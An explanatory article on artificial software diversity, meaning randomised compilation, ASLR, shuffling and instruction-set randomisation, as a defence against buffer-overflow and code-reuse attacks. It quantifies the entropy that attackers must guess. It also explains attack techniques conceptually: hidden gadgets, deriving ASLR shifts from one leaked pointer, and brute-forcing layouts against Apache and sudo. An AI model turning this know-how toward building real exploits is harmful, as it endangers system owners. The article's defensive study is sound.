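# Artificial diversity in software: randomising programs to stop one exploit from working everywhere

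## Why can one exploit break into a very large number of machines?

Artificial diversity is a family of computer-security techniques that deliberately make copies of the same program differ from one another. Users do not see the differences, which may be in where a piece of code sits in memory or which of two equivalent instructions does a given job. Most attacks on software depend on such details, so an attack built against one copy may fail on another. Usually the compiler, which translates source code into the instructions a processor runs, introduces the differences automatically, or the operating system does so as it loads the program. Researchers call the resulting versions variants.

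Artificial diversity is a response to the way people distribute software, which leaves millions of machines running the same operating systems, browsers and servers, often byte for byte. If one of these programs has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make it do what it should not, every machine running that program has the same flaw. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine, steal data or cause a crash, and the same exploit works on all of them. Security researchers call such a population a monoculture, a term borrowed from farming.

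### What an attacker has to know

A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory, a long row of numbered bytes. The number of a byte is its address. A pointer is an address the program stores so that it can find something again later. Languages such as C rely on the programmer to check that data fits the space set aside for it. If the programmer forgets, an attacker may be able to read or write memory that should be out of reach. This kind of flaw is called memory corruption.

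The buffer overflow is the classic case. When a program calls a function, the processor stores the address it must return to. That return address sits on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's working data, including any buffer (a space of fixed size) for input. If the input is longer than the buffer and nothing checks its length, the surplus overwrites adjacent memory. With the right input, an attacker can replace the return address with one they have chosen, and the processor jumps there when the function finishes.

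*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) describes a published attack on lpr, a Linux printing program that ran with full administrator rights. The attacker started lpr with a long argument containing machine instructions, and lpr copied the argument into a buffer too small to hold it. The overflow replaced the return address with the address of the original copy of the argument. The processor then ran the instructions there, which opened a command shell with administrator rights.

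That attack depended on the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address and the exact address of the code to run. The attacker didn't have to guess either number, because the compiler had set the distance when it built the program and Linux put command-line arguments in a predictable place. If either number had been wrong, the processor would probably have jumped to bytes that made no sense as instructions, and lpr would have crashed without giving anyone control. Forrest and colleagues called such attack scripts "brittle" for this reason.

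Operating systems have since blocked the method used in the lpr attack by marking each page of memory as either writable or executable, never both at once, so instructions that an attacker smuggles in as data will not run. Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of software diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, describes how a code-reuse attack strings together pieces of the target program, sometimes whole functions and sometimes much shorter snippets called gadgets. A gadget may only move one number or add two, and it typically ends in a return instruction, so an attacker who controls the stack can lay out a list of return addresses and make the processor run one gadget after another. The attacker must know the address of every gadget in the chain, whereas the lpr attack required only one code address.

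An attacker can find all of this out easily because every copy of the program is identical. Larsen and colleagues point out that attackers can download the program their victims run and probe it on their own machines. Every distance and address they find this way is the same on the victims' machines.

### Paying once and paying per victim

Writing an exploit is skilled work. In *E unibus pluram* (2010), Michael Franz, a compiler researcher at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that the work is worthwhile for attackers because they can use one exploit against millions of machines running the same binary (a program's finished machine code).

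Suppose an attacker spends D to find a vulnerability, A to fit an exploit to the program's layout, and c to attack each machine. Attacking N identical machines costs D + A + cN, so the share of D and A per machine approaches zero as N grows. If the machines have k different layouts and each layout needs its own fitting, attacking them all costs D + kA + cN. With invented figures of $50,000 each for D and A and one cent for c, attacking a million identical machines costs $110,000, or 11 cents each. If every machine had its own layout, and practice had reduced A to $100 per layout, attacking the million machines would cost a little over $100 million.

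D does not multiply with the number of variants, because variants built from the same source code mostly share its flaws. The defence therefore depends on A, and on whether the attacker really has to repeat that work for every layout. An attacker who can guess the layout, read it from the victim's memory, or automate fitting the exploit to it needs far less effort.

The effort an attacker spends on each victim also depends on how common the target is. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, gave the name "monoculture penalty" to the extra risk that popular products carry. Popular products attract attackers, and an attempt to spread to a random machine succeeds more often when most machines run the same product.

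Attackers have long used automation to reach more victims. A worm is a program that breaks into a machine, copies itself there and moves on to the next one without a person directing it. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) observed in *CyberInsecurity* that Slammer and Nimda, two worms of the early 2000s, spread fast because they had to guess so little about their targets. Slammer exploited a flaw whose patch was already six months old. Security specialists call such a flaw an N-day, meaning one that is public and patched but still present wherever nobody has installed the update.

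In mass scanning, an attacker tries a ready-made exploit on one internet address after another. *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004) cites one estimate that perhaps 10% of internet backbone traffic was scanning, and another from Lawrence Berkeley that 40% of its incoming connection requests were related to attacks. Both figures are more than twenty years old and are a poor guide to present volumes, but they show that each extra attempt already took little effort.

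The newest form of automated attack uses an AI agent that also writes the exploit. Worms and scanners lower c, but a skilled person still has to do the work measured by D and A. An agent lowers D and A, and if A falls far enough, an attacker can repeat the work measured by A for every variant.

### Where the idea came from

Fred Cohen, best known for early research on computer viruses, was the first to propose diversity as a defence. In his 1993 article *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, he blamed the success of attacks largely on "the static nature of defense, and the dynamic nature of attack", and proposed having a machine generate many equivalent versions of a program. Lundquist, Mohan and Hamlen (2016), in *Searching for Software Diversity*, trace the defence to this article and suggest that Cohen saw the value of diversity for defenders because he had already seen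 it work for attackers. In his 1986 dissertation, he had observed that viruses which keep changing will defeat any fixed method of detection.

Four years later, Forrest and colleagues explained the idea through biology. They wrote that ecosystems become vulnerable to disease and fire when they lose their variety, and that each vertebrate has its own immune system, which helps keep an infection from spreading through a population. Computer manufacturers, by contrast, aim to make their machines alike. There was also a precedent in computing, since investigators of the Morris worm of 1988 had noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine.

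Forrest and colleagues' rule for where to add variety was to "avoid unnecessary consistency". The definition of a programming language specifies some of what a program does and leaves the rest open, such as the order in which variables lie in memory. Compilers usually make these open choices the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues wanted them made at random, so that correct programs would behave as before but exploits that relied on the usual choices would fail.

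To try this, they changed the widely used compiler gcc to add a random amount of padding, between 8 and 64 bytes in steps of 8, to any request for more than 16 bytes of stack space. The padding altered the distance that the lpr attack relied on, and the attack failed. It made a negligible difference to running time on the two programs they measured. The demonstration was small, with eight possible paddings and one exploit. They noted that the original copy of the attacker's argument still sat at a predictable address, and proposed randomising that too.

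Forrest and colleagues also answered a likely objection from security engineers, who distrust "security through obscurity", meaning protection that depends on nobody learning how a system works. They argued that all security relies on keeping something secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key, and that a random layout is another such secret, which a machine generates afresh for each copy. The comparison holds only as long as the layout stays secret, and programs were never designed to protect their memory layout the way they protect a key.

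### The monoculture dispute

The argument reached a wider public in September 2003, when Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* through a computer-industry trade group that had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases. They cited a figure of 94% for Windows' share of consumer client software sold in the United States. Their main worry was cascade failure, in which each captured machine attacks the next. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but not against a cascade if the spares have the same vulnerability. They wanted governments to limit any one operating system to 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him over the report.

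One critic, the security specialist Marcus Ranum, argued that there was no monoculture, since every Windows machine has its own mixture of patches, firewall rules and antivirus software. Geer answered in 2004 that machines need not be identical to form a monoculture, as long as enough of them share a vulnerability. Geer seems to have been right, at least about memory corruption, because a firewall may block an exploit but does not change the memory addresses inside the program it protects.

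Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer at a conference in June 2004 and disputed his remedy. According to CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten's account of the event, Charney argued that if two operating systems had equal shares, attackers would learn to attack both. They might not even need to, since Slammer had caused havoc while infecting less than 0.2% of machines on the internet. Felten voted for both speakers because he thought monoculture was dangerous but its critics had no convincing cure.

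Others raised the issue of cost. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange, Dave Aucsmith said that no airline guards against design defects by flying as many types of aircraft as it can. Airlines standardise because it is cheaper.

By 2010 Schneier, a co-author of the report, had softened his position considerably. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still held that monoculture was dangerous, but noted that the Storm worm had reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims because of the variety that Ranum had described. He added that one system locked down by experts is safer than two run by people who know neither well, and that for a network "two is little better than one".

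The infection figures are stronger evidence against the 50% cap than against the diagnosis. If a worm can do great damage by infecting a fraction of a per cent of machines, halving the number of susceptible machines will probably not prevent that damage. Nimda could already spread through any of five vulnerabilities, so a worm with one exploit for each of two operating systems was plausible. Useful diversity would need thousands or millions of kinds of machine, far more than the market offered. Bradner (2004) doubted that anyone could name more than three possible suppliers of personal-computer operating systems.

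### Different products and different copies

Buying different products takes more effort than randomising copies of one product. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, estimated that two unlike systems take about twice as much effort to attack as one, but also about twice as much to defend. A compiler, by contrast, can produce another variant with almost no extra effort, and administrators still have only one product to learn. Schneier also objected that an intruder can enter a mixed network through a hole in any of its products. This objection is much weaker for compiler-generated variants, since they are all built from the same source and should introduce no new holes.

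Machine-made variants differ only internally, which limits their protection. Lundquist and colleagues give the example of cross-site scripting, where a website fails to clean up what one user types and so delivers an attacker's script to other users. A tool that preserves what the program does will preserve that failure in every copy. Two unrelated products might not share it, and neither might two programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification, though that approach is even more expensive.

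The US Air Force had to choose between these strategies in practice. It planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop machines, and in October 2007 the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider gathered specialists to consider the risk. Their findings, in Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sort attacks by what they exploit:

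- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set a machine up.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the design or code of the software.
- Trust attacks exploit one machine's misplaced trust in another.

A single configuration, built carefully by experts, removes many openings for configuration attacks, but it leaves every machine open to the same technology attacks. The group therefore recommended going ahead with the monoculture and adding automated diversity. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination a very sensible defence. Windows Vista already had some automated diversity through address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads a program's parts at random addresses.

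The advice had weaknesses. The participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, but had no data to confirm it. They also warned that randomisation protects only with some probability, and that when it works it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is still a serious problem for a military command system that has to stay up.

In 2010 Franz proposed giving every user a unique binary. An online app store would run a "multicompiler" that makes new random choices each time someone downloads a program. In 1997 Forrest and colleagues had thought a separate executable for each machine too expensive. Franz timed a full build of the Firefox browser at about 30 minutes on one server and estimated the cost at 9 cents a copy, using cloud-computing prices from early 2010.

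He also expected diversity to make security updates less useful to attackers, who often compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it repairs, then attack users who have not yet installed it. If each user's copy is unique and each update fits only that copy, an attacker who intercepts someone else's update has no matching original to compare it with. This protects only the binary. If the source code is public, as Firefox's is, anyone can read the repair there.

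Franz acknowledged that diversity on this scale did not yet exist, and that nobody could weigh its drawbacks against its benefits without building it. One question he left open was whether the method resembles cryptography, where an opponent can know the whole algorithm and still fail without the key, or whether knowing how the multicompiler makes its choices would help an attacker.

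## What can be randomised, and at what stage?

Each technique of artificial diversity randomises only some of the details that an exploit depends on. Larsen and colleagues classify the techniques by what they change and when they change it. When a technique is applied affects what it can change, since a tool that starts from source code can change far more than one that has only the compiled program.

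### A function with two gadgets

The short function below stores a value in memory and adds 5 to a number. Its caller supplies the number in eax, the value in edx and the memory address for the value in ecx. These are registers, the small named storage slots inside a processor (here a 32-bit Intel one). The function returns the sum in eax. The addresses and bytes are in hexadecimal (base 16, with A to F as the extra digits).

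```
address  bytes            instruction       effect
1000     53               push ebx          save the caller's ebx on the stack
1001     BB 05 00 00 00   mov  ebx, 5       ebx = 5
1006     89 11            mov  [ecx], edx   store the value
1008     01 C3            add  ebx, eax     ebx = 5 + the number
100A     89 D8            mov  eax, ebx     put the result in eax
100C     5B               pop  ebx          restore the caller's ebx
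100D     C3               ret               return to the caller
```

An attacker who controls the stack could use the last two instructions, at 100C, as a gadget. It moves a number of the attacker's choice from the stack into ebx, and the return instruction then jumps to the next gadget.

A second gadget begins at 1007, halfway through an instruction. Intel instructions vary in length, and the processor starts decoding at whatever byte it jumps to. From 1007 it decodes 11 01 C3 as "add eax and the carry bit to the number stored at the address in ecx", followed by "return". The compiler generated neither of these instructions. *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) uses the same four bytes, 89 11 01 C3, to show how such hidden gadgets arise and how diversity can remove them.

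### Moving whole modules

ASLR moves whole modules. A module is a program's main file or a library it loads (a file of functions that many programs share). An early design, in the PaX security patches for the Linux kernel, divides a program's memory into three regions: the main program and the data area that follows it, the libraries and other mapped files, and the stack. Each time a program starts, the kernel draws a random number for each region and shifts everything in the region by that amount. On 32-bit Intel machines, the number has 24 random bits for the stack and 16 for each of the other two regions.

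Suppose ASLR shifts the module that contains the example function by 7A3000. The function now starts at 7A4000, and its gadgets are at 7A4007 and 7A400C. An exploit that jumps to 1007 will miss the gadget and probably crash the program. The function's bytes are unchanged, so it still works.

ASLR also leaves the distances inside the module unchanged, which is its main weakness. Suppose the attacker's own copy has a printing function at 8450, and an information leak (a flaw or side effect that reveals part of the secret layout) shows that the victim's copy has it at 7AB450. The difference between the two addresses is the shift, 7A3000. Adding the shift to 1007 gives the address of the hidden gadget, and the same method works for every other gadget in the module. *Oreo* (2024), a proposal for protecting ASLR against leaks through the processor's hardware, acknowledges that a single leaked pointer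 is enough to defeat this kind of randomisation.

ASLR shifts a whole module by a single amount because jump and call instructions usually contain the distance to their target, and those distances stay correct if everything moves together. To move the pieces separately, a tool has to find and correct each distance, but build tools normally discard the information that would help. Koo, Chen and colleagues, in *Compiler-assisted Code Randomization*, showed this loss in a snippet with four such distances. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, filled in the distances for three short jumps and left no record of them in its output. The linker, which joins separately compiled files into one program, filled in the distance for the remaining call, and the finished program had no record of any of the four.

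Libraries may even share a shift with one another. PaX starts its search for free memory at one random address and puts each library in the first gap that is big enough. In a comment on the Linux news site LWN, the PaX Team said it does not draw a separate random number for each library because that would split free memory into small pieces, and because an attacker usually needs the address of only one library anyway.

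ASLR leaves some code at fixed addresses. It can move the main program only if developers compile it as position-independent code, which runs correctly at any address. According to a FreeBSD manual page, a main program compiled any other way stays at its usual address, although its libraries still move. *Smashing the Gadgets* (Pappas, Polychronakis and Keromytis, 2012) reported that both Windows and Linux still had modules at fixed addresses, where attackers could find gadgets in advance. Specialised systems may lack ASLR altogether. *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (Wollman and Hastings, 2026) describes OSv, a minimal operating system that shares one address space with a single application. Every instance had almost the same layout until Wollman and Hastings randomised the positions of the application and its stacks.

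KASLR applies the same method to the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a Linux machine boots, it places the kernel in one of 512 slots spaced 2 MiB apart, according to *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation in Intel's Latest ISA* (2025). The kernel stays there until the next boot. *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, adds that the kernel can also place its loadable modules, stacks and dynamic memory at separate random positions. An attacker who learns an address in one of these areas must still locate the others.

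### Shuffling functions and blocks

Fine-grained randomisation changes the order or content of the code inside a module, so that one leaked address reveals less. Its coarsest form shuffles whole functions. *Shakedown* (2018), which describes a compiler tool for an industrial device, combines three ways of doing this:

- It reorders the functions that come from the same source file.
- It adds gaps of random size between functions, which moves them but keeps their order.
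- It changes the order in which the linker joins the compiled files.

If such a tool moves the example function to 5230, its gadgets move to 5237 and 523C. An attacker can no longer calculate these addresses from the location of the printing function, but can still calculate them from the address of the example function, because nothing inside that function has changed. Koo and colleagues therefore consider function shuffling too weak, and recommend shuffling at least the basic blocks.

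A basic block is a sequence of instructions that the processor always executes from beginning to end, with no jumps except at the end. A tool can put a function's blocks in any order if it adds a jump wherever one block used to run straight into the next. An attacker can then no longer assume that code within a function stays together. But each block stays intact. The example function is a single block, so it would move as one piece, and a tool has to change the instructions to break up its gadgets.

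### Changing the instructions

The simplest change is to insert a no-operation instruction, or NOP, which tells the processor to do nothing. Homescu and colleagues built a compiler that places a NOP before each instruction with a chosen probability. It picks at random from five kinds of NOP, one of which is one byte long and the rest two. Each insertion pushes all the later code further along, so gadgets near the end of a program move over a much wider range than those near the start.

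A compiler can also replace an instruction with an equivalent. Intel processors accept two encodings for adding one register to another, so `add ebx, eax` may be 01 C3 or 03 D8. The compiler can also swap two neighbouring instructions if neither needs the other's result, or use a different register for the same purpose. The table shows what the processor would read at the two old gadget addresses after each change, with the function still starting at 1000.

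| Change | At 1007 | At 100C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Add to memory, then return | Load ebx from the stack, then return |
| NOP placed before `add` | Add to an unrelated memory address, probably causing a crash | The middle of `mov eax, ebx`, which decodes as a floating-point comparison |
| `add` moved ahead of the store | Return | Load ebx from the stack, then return |
| `add` encoded as 03 D8 | Add to a different memory address, with no return after it | Load ebx from the stack, then return |
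| esi used in place of ebx | Add to memory, then an invalid instruction | Load esi from the stack, then return |

All five versions behave the same way for the caller. If the number is 7, each returns 12 and stores the same value. The version with esi saves and restores that register, as the original did with ebx.

Several of the changes break the hidden gadget and leave the other one intact, so a diversifying compiler combines them. This is the function after a move to 5230, with a NOP, the other encoding of `add`, and esi in place of ebx:

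```
address  bytes            instruction
5230     56               push esi
5231     BE 05 00 00 00   mov  esi, 5
5236     89 11            mov  [ecx], edx
5238     90               nop
5239     03 F0            add  esi, eax
523B     89 F0            mov  eax, esi
523D     5E               pop  esi
523E     C3               ret
```

An exploit that jumps to 1007 or 100C now lands in a different function. The hidden gadget no longer exists. The gadget at the end has a new address and a different effect, but an attacker who could read this copy's memory could still use it.

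Hidden gadgets depend on instructions of varying length, but small changes can also break ordinary gadgets. *Constraint-Based Software Diversification for Efficient Mitigation of Code-Reuse Attacks* (Tsoupidi, Castañeda Lozano and Baudry, 2020) gives an example for MIPS, a processor type common in embedded devices. A gadget at a known address loads two registers from the stack. If the compiler schedules the first load one step earlier, an attacker who jumps to the old address finds a NOP there, and the first register never receives the attacker's data.

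The DivCon compiler treats code generation as a problem with many valid solutions. It first finds the fastest version of a function, then searches for others that are sufficiently different and no more than a set percentage slower. For example, two variants of a factorial function place a branch one step apart and keep a temporary value in different registers. The number of solutions depends on the program. An instruction must come after any instruction whose result it uses, so there is little to reorder when every step depends on the previous one.

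Homescu and colleagues give another reason why counting the possible variants can mislead. If a compiler inserts a row of NOPs in front of a gadget, a jump to the old address may run through the NOPs and still reach the gadget. They instead count "surviving gadgets", which do the same thing at the same position in two copies. In their tests, fewer than 4% of gadgets survived NOP insertion. When they compared 30 diversified copies, the gadgets that survived most often were near the beginning and end of the program, and they traced these to the C runtime's setup code.

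Pappas and colleagues made similar changes to finished Windows programs, without source code. They replaced instructions only with others of the same total length, because inserting anything would have moved code, and they had no reliable way to correct for that. They also shuffled the instructions that restore saved registers at the end of a function. With three registers there are six possible orders, so an attacker who needs particular values in two of them has a one in six chance of guessing right. Across 5,235 program files, their method could alter about 77% of gadgets, but it could remove only about 10% completely. It changed the other altered gadgets in ways that an attacker might guess.

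Their method also leaves every function at its original address, so an attack that calls whole functions still works. *Juggling the Gadgets* (Koo and Polychronakis, 2016) later moved the gadgets this method left in place.

These methods overlap with obfuscation, which makes a program hard to understand. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) separates the two by purpose: diversification changes a program's footprint in memory, while obfuscation hides what the code does and often adds a lot of junk code. It also notes that malware authors use diversification to change the features that antivirus software looks for.

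### Stack frames, data structures and the heap

The layout of the stack can also be randomised, because moving code does nothing against an attacker who only wants to overwrite data. Each function call has its own section of the stack, called a stack frame. Forrest and colleagues tried random padding. Larsen and colleagues list other options, such as changing the order of variables, making the stack grow in the opposite direction, or placing each new frame somewhere random instead of next to its caller's.

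*Defending Buffer Overflows in WebAssembly* (2026) applies padding to WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in web browsers. At the start of each function, the modified code generates a random number and uses six of its bits to shift the stack pointer, which gives 64 possible shifts. It restores the pointer when the function ends. An attacker who overflows a buffer in one function can't be sure where the caller's data begins, but the variables inside each frame keep their order.

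Programs also group related values into structures, such as a user record with a name, an identity number and a set of permissions. To change the permissions, an attacker who can write to the record has to know how far they are from its start. A compiler can put the fields in a random order, and Linux offers this for sensitive kernel structures. According to the kernel's documentation, the order is random per build, so everyone who installs the same ready-made kernel gets the same one, and an attacker needs to learn it only once per build.

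The heap is the memory that a program requests as it runs. A typical attack on it exploits a use-after-free flaw, in which a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using its old pointer to it. If the attacker's data is then stored in that memory, the program uses that data as if it were the original. Ordinary allocators, the routines that hand out heap memory, make this easy because they reuse freed memory in predictable ways.

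Randomising allocators scatter objects across memory so that an attacker can't predict where each one will land. DieHarder, cited in *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025), also keeps its own records away from the objects so that an overflow can't easily corrupt them, but it breaks memory into many small fragments. Wang, Xu and Asokan (2024) observe in *S2malloc* that an attacker can repeat a failed attempt until it succeeds. Their allocator starts each object at a random point within its block and places check values in free blocks to detect attempts. The fields within an object still stay the same distance apart unless the compiler has shuffled them too.

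### Encodings and interfaces

Another approach changes how the machine represents a program, rather than where its parts are in memory. Instruction-set randomisation stores the program's code in scrambled form and unscrambles each instruction just before the processor runs it. The simplest method combines every byte with a secret key by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that restores the original when applied twice with the same key. With the key 5A, the return instruction C3 is stored as 99. If an attacker injects an ordinary C3, the system unscrambles it too, and the processor receives 99, which is a different instruction.

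Instruction-set randomisation defeats injected code but not code-reuse attacks. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* (2017) explains that an attacker can jump to any of the program's own instructions and the system will unscramble them correctly. Most versions also need special hardware, as *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) points out, and without it they slow programs down considerably. Since operating systems now block the execution of ordinary data, instruction-set randomisation seems to add little protection against most attacks.

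A program can scramble its data in the same way, by combining each value with a random mask when storing it and removing the mask when reading it. An attacker who overwrites a masked value can't predict what the program will read. *Steroids for DOPed Applications* (2020), which presents a tool for building attacks that alter only data, lists several such defences and notes that they need source code and may not cover all of a program's data.

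A related method, constant blinding, protects browsers and other programs that compile scripts as they run. An attacker can hide instructions in a script's numbers, hoping the compiler will copy them unchanged into executable memory. With blinding, the compiler writes each number in masked form and adds code to recover it.

A defender can also rename the interfaces between programs. A program asks the kernel to open a file or start another program by giving a system call number, and these numbers are normally the same on every machine with the same operating system. Larsen and colleagues describe a scheme by Chew and Song that gives each machine its own system call numbers and library function names. Injected code that uses the standard numbers then can't affect anything outside the program it has entered. The operating system has to adapt every legitimate program to the new numbers. An attacker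 can still make system calls without knowing the numbers by reusing the program's own code for making them. In *Cyberdiversity*, Kravvaritis, Mitropoulos and Spinellis (2010) mention that researchers have applied the idea to SQL, the database query language, to guard against commands that an attacker inserts into a query.

### Choosing a stage

Larsen and colleagues compare what a tool can do at each stage of a program's life, from writing to updating. The table covers the stages up to loading. Its last column applies when an attacker has downloaded a copy of the program and wants to attack someone else's.

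| Stage | What it needs | What it can change | What a downloaded copy reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source code or a specification, and someone to write each version | Anything, including the algorithm | Mistakes that the versions share |
| Compilation | Source code and a compiler that the defender can modify | Instructions, registers, stack frames, data structures | Shared flaws and surviving gadgets |
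| Linking | Compiled files from before the final link, usually with debug data | Order of functions and files | Shared flaws and unchanged function contents |
| Installation | A rewriting tool on each machine, and accurate disassembly or extra data from the compiler | Code in the finished file | The file as it was before randomisation |
| Loading | A suitable loader and movable code | Module addresses, sometimes smaller pieces | With ASLR, every distance inside a module |

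Until recently, writing each version of a program separately was practical only in fields such as aerospace and car-making, because each version needed its own team. Campos (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, notes that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write many versions cheaply. *PatchyBFT* (2026) uses them to diversify systems that must keep working when some of their parts fail. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) suggests that AI agents could also adapt diversity to each system, since a method that suits one program rarely suits another.

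Compilation offers the widest choice of automatic changes, because the compiler already tracks which instructions depend on one another and where each variable is. The open-source Multicompiler, for example, has separate settings for shuffling functions, stack frames and registers and for inserting NOPs. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) notes that the Multicompiler builds on an old version of the LLVM compiler. Tools that work at the linking stage can be used with compilers that only the vendor can modify. They also process the whole program at once, whereas a compiler usually handles one source file at a time.

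If the vendor makes the variants, users need no extra tools, but they have to trust the vendor to make the random choices well and keep them secret. The vendor also has to build and distribute a different file for each user. Larsen and colleagues report that reusing the steps common to all variants can cut compilation time by up to 92%, but this doesn't make distribution easier. Koo and colleagues argue that vendors are unlikely to accept this arrangement, partly because download networks save effort by storing one file and sending it to everybody.

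Randomising at installation avoids this and does not need the vendor's help. However, it requires disassembly, which means recovering the instructions from a finished program. This is difficult because code and data are mixed in the file, and no method can always tell them apart. Mistaking one for the other may break the program, so a cautious tool leaves some code unchanged. Rewriting the file also invalidates its digital signature, which the operating system uses to check for tampering. The rewriting tool also gives attackers a new target on every machine.

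Randomising a program as it loads leaves the signed file intact and can produce a new layout each time the program starts. It may use more memory, because programs that normally share one copy of a library's code can't share it if each needs a different layout. A few things can only be randomised while the program runs, such as the positions of heap objects and the code that a browser compiles from a script.

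Koo and colleagues tried to combine the advantages. In their system, the compiler adds a compact record of every block and reference to the program file, and the vendor distributes the same file to everyone. A small tool on the user's machine then uses the record to shuffle the blocks without disassembling the program. Because the same bug can crash each copy at a different address, the vendor also uses the record to translate crash reports back to the original layout.

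### What a downloaded copy gives away

When every user downloads the same file, an attacker facing ASLR only has to learn how far each module has been shifted in memory. If a tool also shuffles the blocks of code at installation or loading, the attacker still knows what every block contains but has to find out where each one is.

When the vendor gives each user a different file, attackers can learn much less about other users' copies from their own. Franz left open whether an attacker who knows how the multicompiler works can predict its output. Homescu and colleagues assume that attackers have the source code and the compiler and lack only the seed, the number from which the compiler derives all its random choices. Anyone who obtains a victim's seed can rebuild that victim's copy exactly and study it.

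The seed is hard to keep secret because the vendor also needs it. Franz proposed storing the seed inside each program so that developers could recreate a user's copy to interpret a crash report or prepare a matching patch. Homescu and colleagues therefore have to assume that nobody can read the download or the crash reports in transit. An attacker who obtained the stored seed through an information leak could also work out the program's whole layout from that one number.

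## How much work does a random layout add for an attacker?

An attacker who can't read a machine's layout has to guess it. Entropy, measured in bits, expresses how hard that is. With n random bits there are 2^n equally likely layouts, so each extra bit doubles the number. Forrest and colleagues compared a random layout to a cryptographic key, but a modern key usually has at least 128 random bits. The layouts of most programs have fewer than 30, so guessing them is sometimes practical.

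### Fixed and changing layouts

Suppose that a wrong guess crashes the program, the program restarts, and the attacker can try again. If the layout stays the same after each restart, the attacker can work through all the possibilities without repeating any. The right one is equally likely to come up at any point, so the chance of succeeding on exactly the first try, the second or any later one is 1/2^n. The expected number of tries is the average of the numbers from 1 to 2^n:

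(1 + 2 + ... + 2^n) / 2^n = (2^n + 1) / 2, or about 2^(n-1)

If the program chooses a new layout after every failure, the attacker can't use past failures to rule out layouts. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^n, so the expected number of tries is 2^n, just as rolling a six takes six throws on average.

Changing the layout between guesses at most doubles the expected work, equivalent to adding one bit of randomness. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed this in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, and noted that changing the layout more than once between guesses adds nothing. If the layout changes, no number of guesses guarantees success. With n bits of randomness, the first 2^n guesses have a 37% chance of all failing, while that many are always enough against a fixed layout.

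### The attack on Apache

Shacham and colleagues tested this on Apache, a widely used web server, running on 32-bit Linux with PaX. PaX randomised 16 bits of the address where the libraries were loaded. It could not change the lowest 12 bits, which give the position within a page of memory, and it left the top 4 alone to keep large stretches of memory free. Apache had no known buffer overflow at the time, so the researchers added one modelled on a flaw in an Oracle module.

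Apache handles connections in child processes, which it creates by copying a parent process and its memory layout. The attack used the overflow to make a function return to a guessed address, hoping to reach a library function that pauses the program. A wrong guess crashed the child and closed the connection at once, and the parent replaced that child with another that had the same layout. The right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which let the attacker work out how far the whole library region had moved. The attacker could then use a second overflow to call the library function that runs commands.

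Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and ranged from 29 to 810. An average search needs 32,768 tries, so the attack made about 152 tries a second. This rate is rough, because a complete search would take 432 seconds at that speed and the slowest trial took almost twice as long. The two machines shared a fast local network, so an attack across the internet would probably have been slower.

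The table applies the same rate to other amounts of entropy.

| Random bits | Expected tries, fixed layout | Time, fixed layout | Time, new layout after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,048 | 14 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 19 | 262,144 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days | 20 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years | 230 years |

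Going from 16 to 28 random bits multiplies the attack time by 2^12, from 216 seconds to 884,736 seconds, or a little over 10 days. A patient attacker could wait that long, so Shacham and colleagues' view that 28 bits would make their attack infeasible depends on somebody noticing 134 million crashes.

### Entropy on 64-bit systems

The Apache experiment is dated, since most servers have moved to 64-bit processors. Shacham and colleagues expected such machines to have at least 40 random bits, but in practice they have fewer. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of ASLR on desktop systems, explains that an ordinary program on a 64-bit Intel processor can typically use 47 bits of address. Twelve of those give the position within a page, which leaves at most 35 to randomise.

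The study measured about 28.8 bits of randomness for the main program and the libraries on Linux 5.17. On Linux 6.4 the large libraries had only 19, because versions since 5.18 align them to 2 MiB boundaries for speed, which removes 9 bits. These included the standard C library, where attackers often find gadgets. Windows 11 had 17 bits for the main program and 19 for libraries, and chose both positions only at boot. On macOS 13.4 with an Apple M1 processor, the main program had fewer than 12 bits.

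These versions of Linux and macOS date from 2022 and 2023, but *LIPPEN* (2026), a proposal for encrypting pointers in hardware, gives a similar range of 19 to 28 bits for the entropy of ASLR.

*The Illusion of Randomness* also tested the 19-bit figure with a real flaw in sudo, a program that lets Linux users run commands as administrator. The attacker already had an account on the machine and could launch sudo repeatedly, getting a new layout each time. The formula predicts 2^19, or 524,288, tries. Over 500 runs, the attack needed 555,765 tries on average and took 33 minutes, or 4 minutes with eight copies running in parallel.

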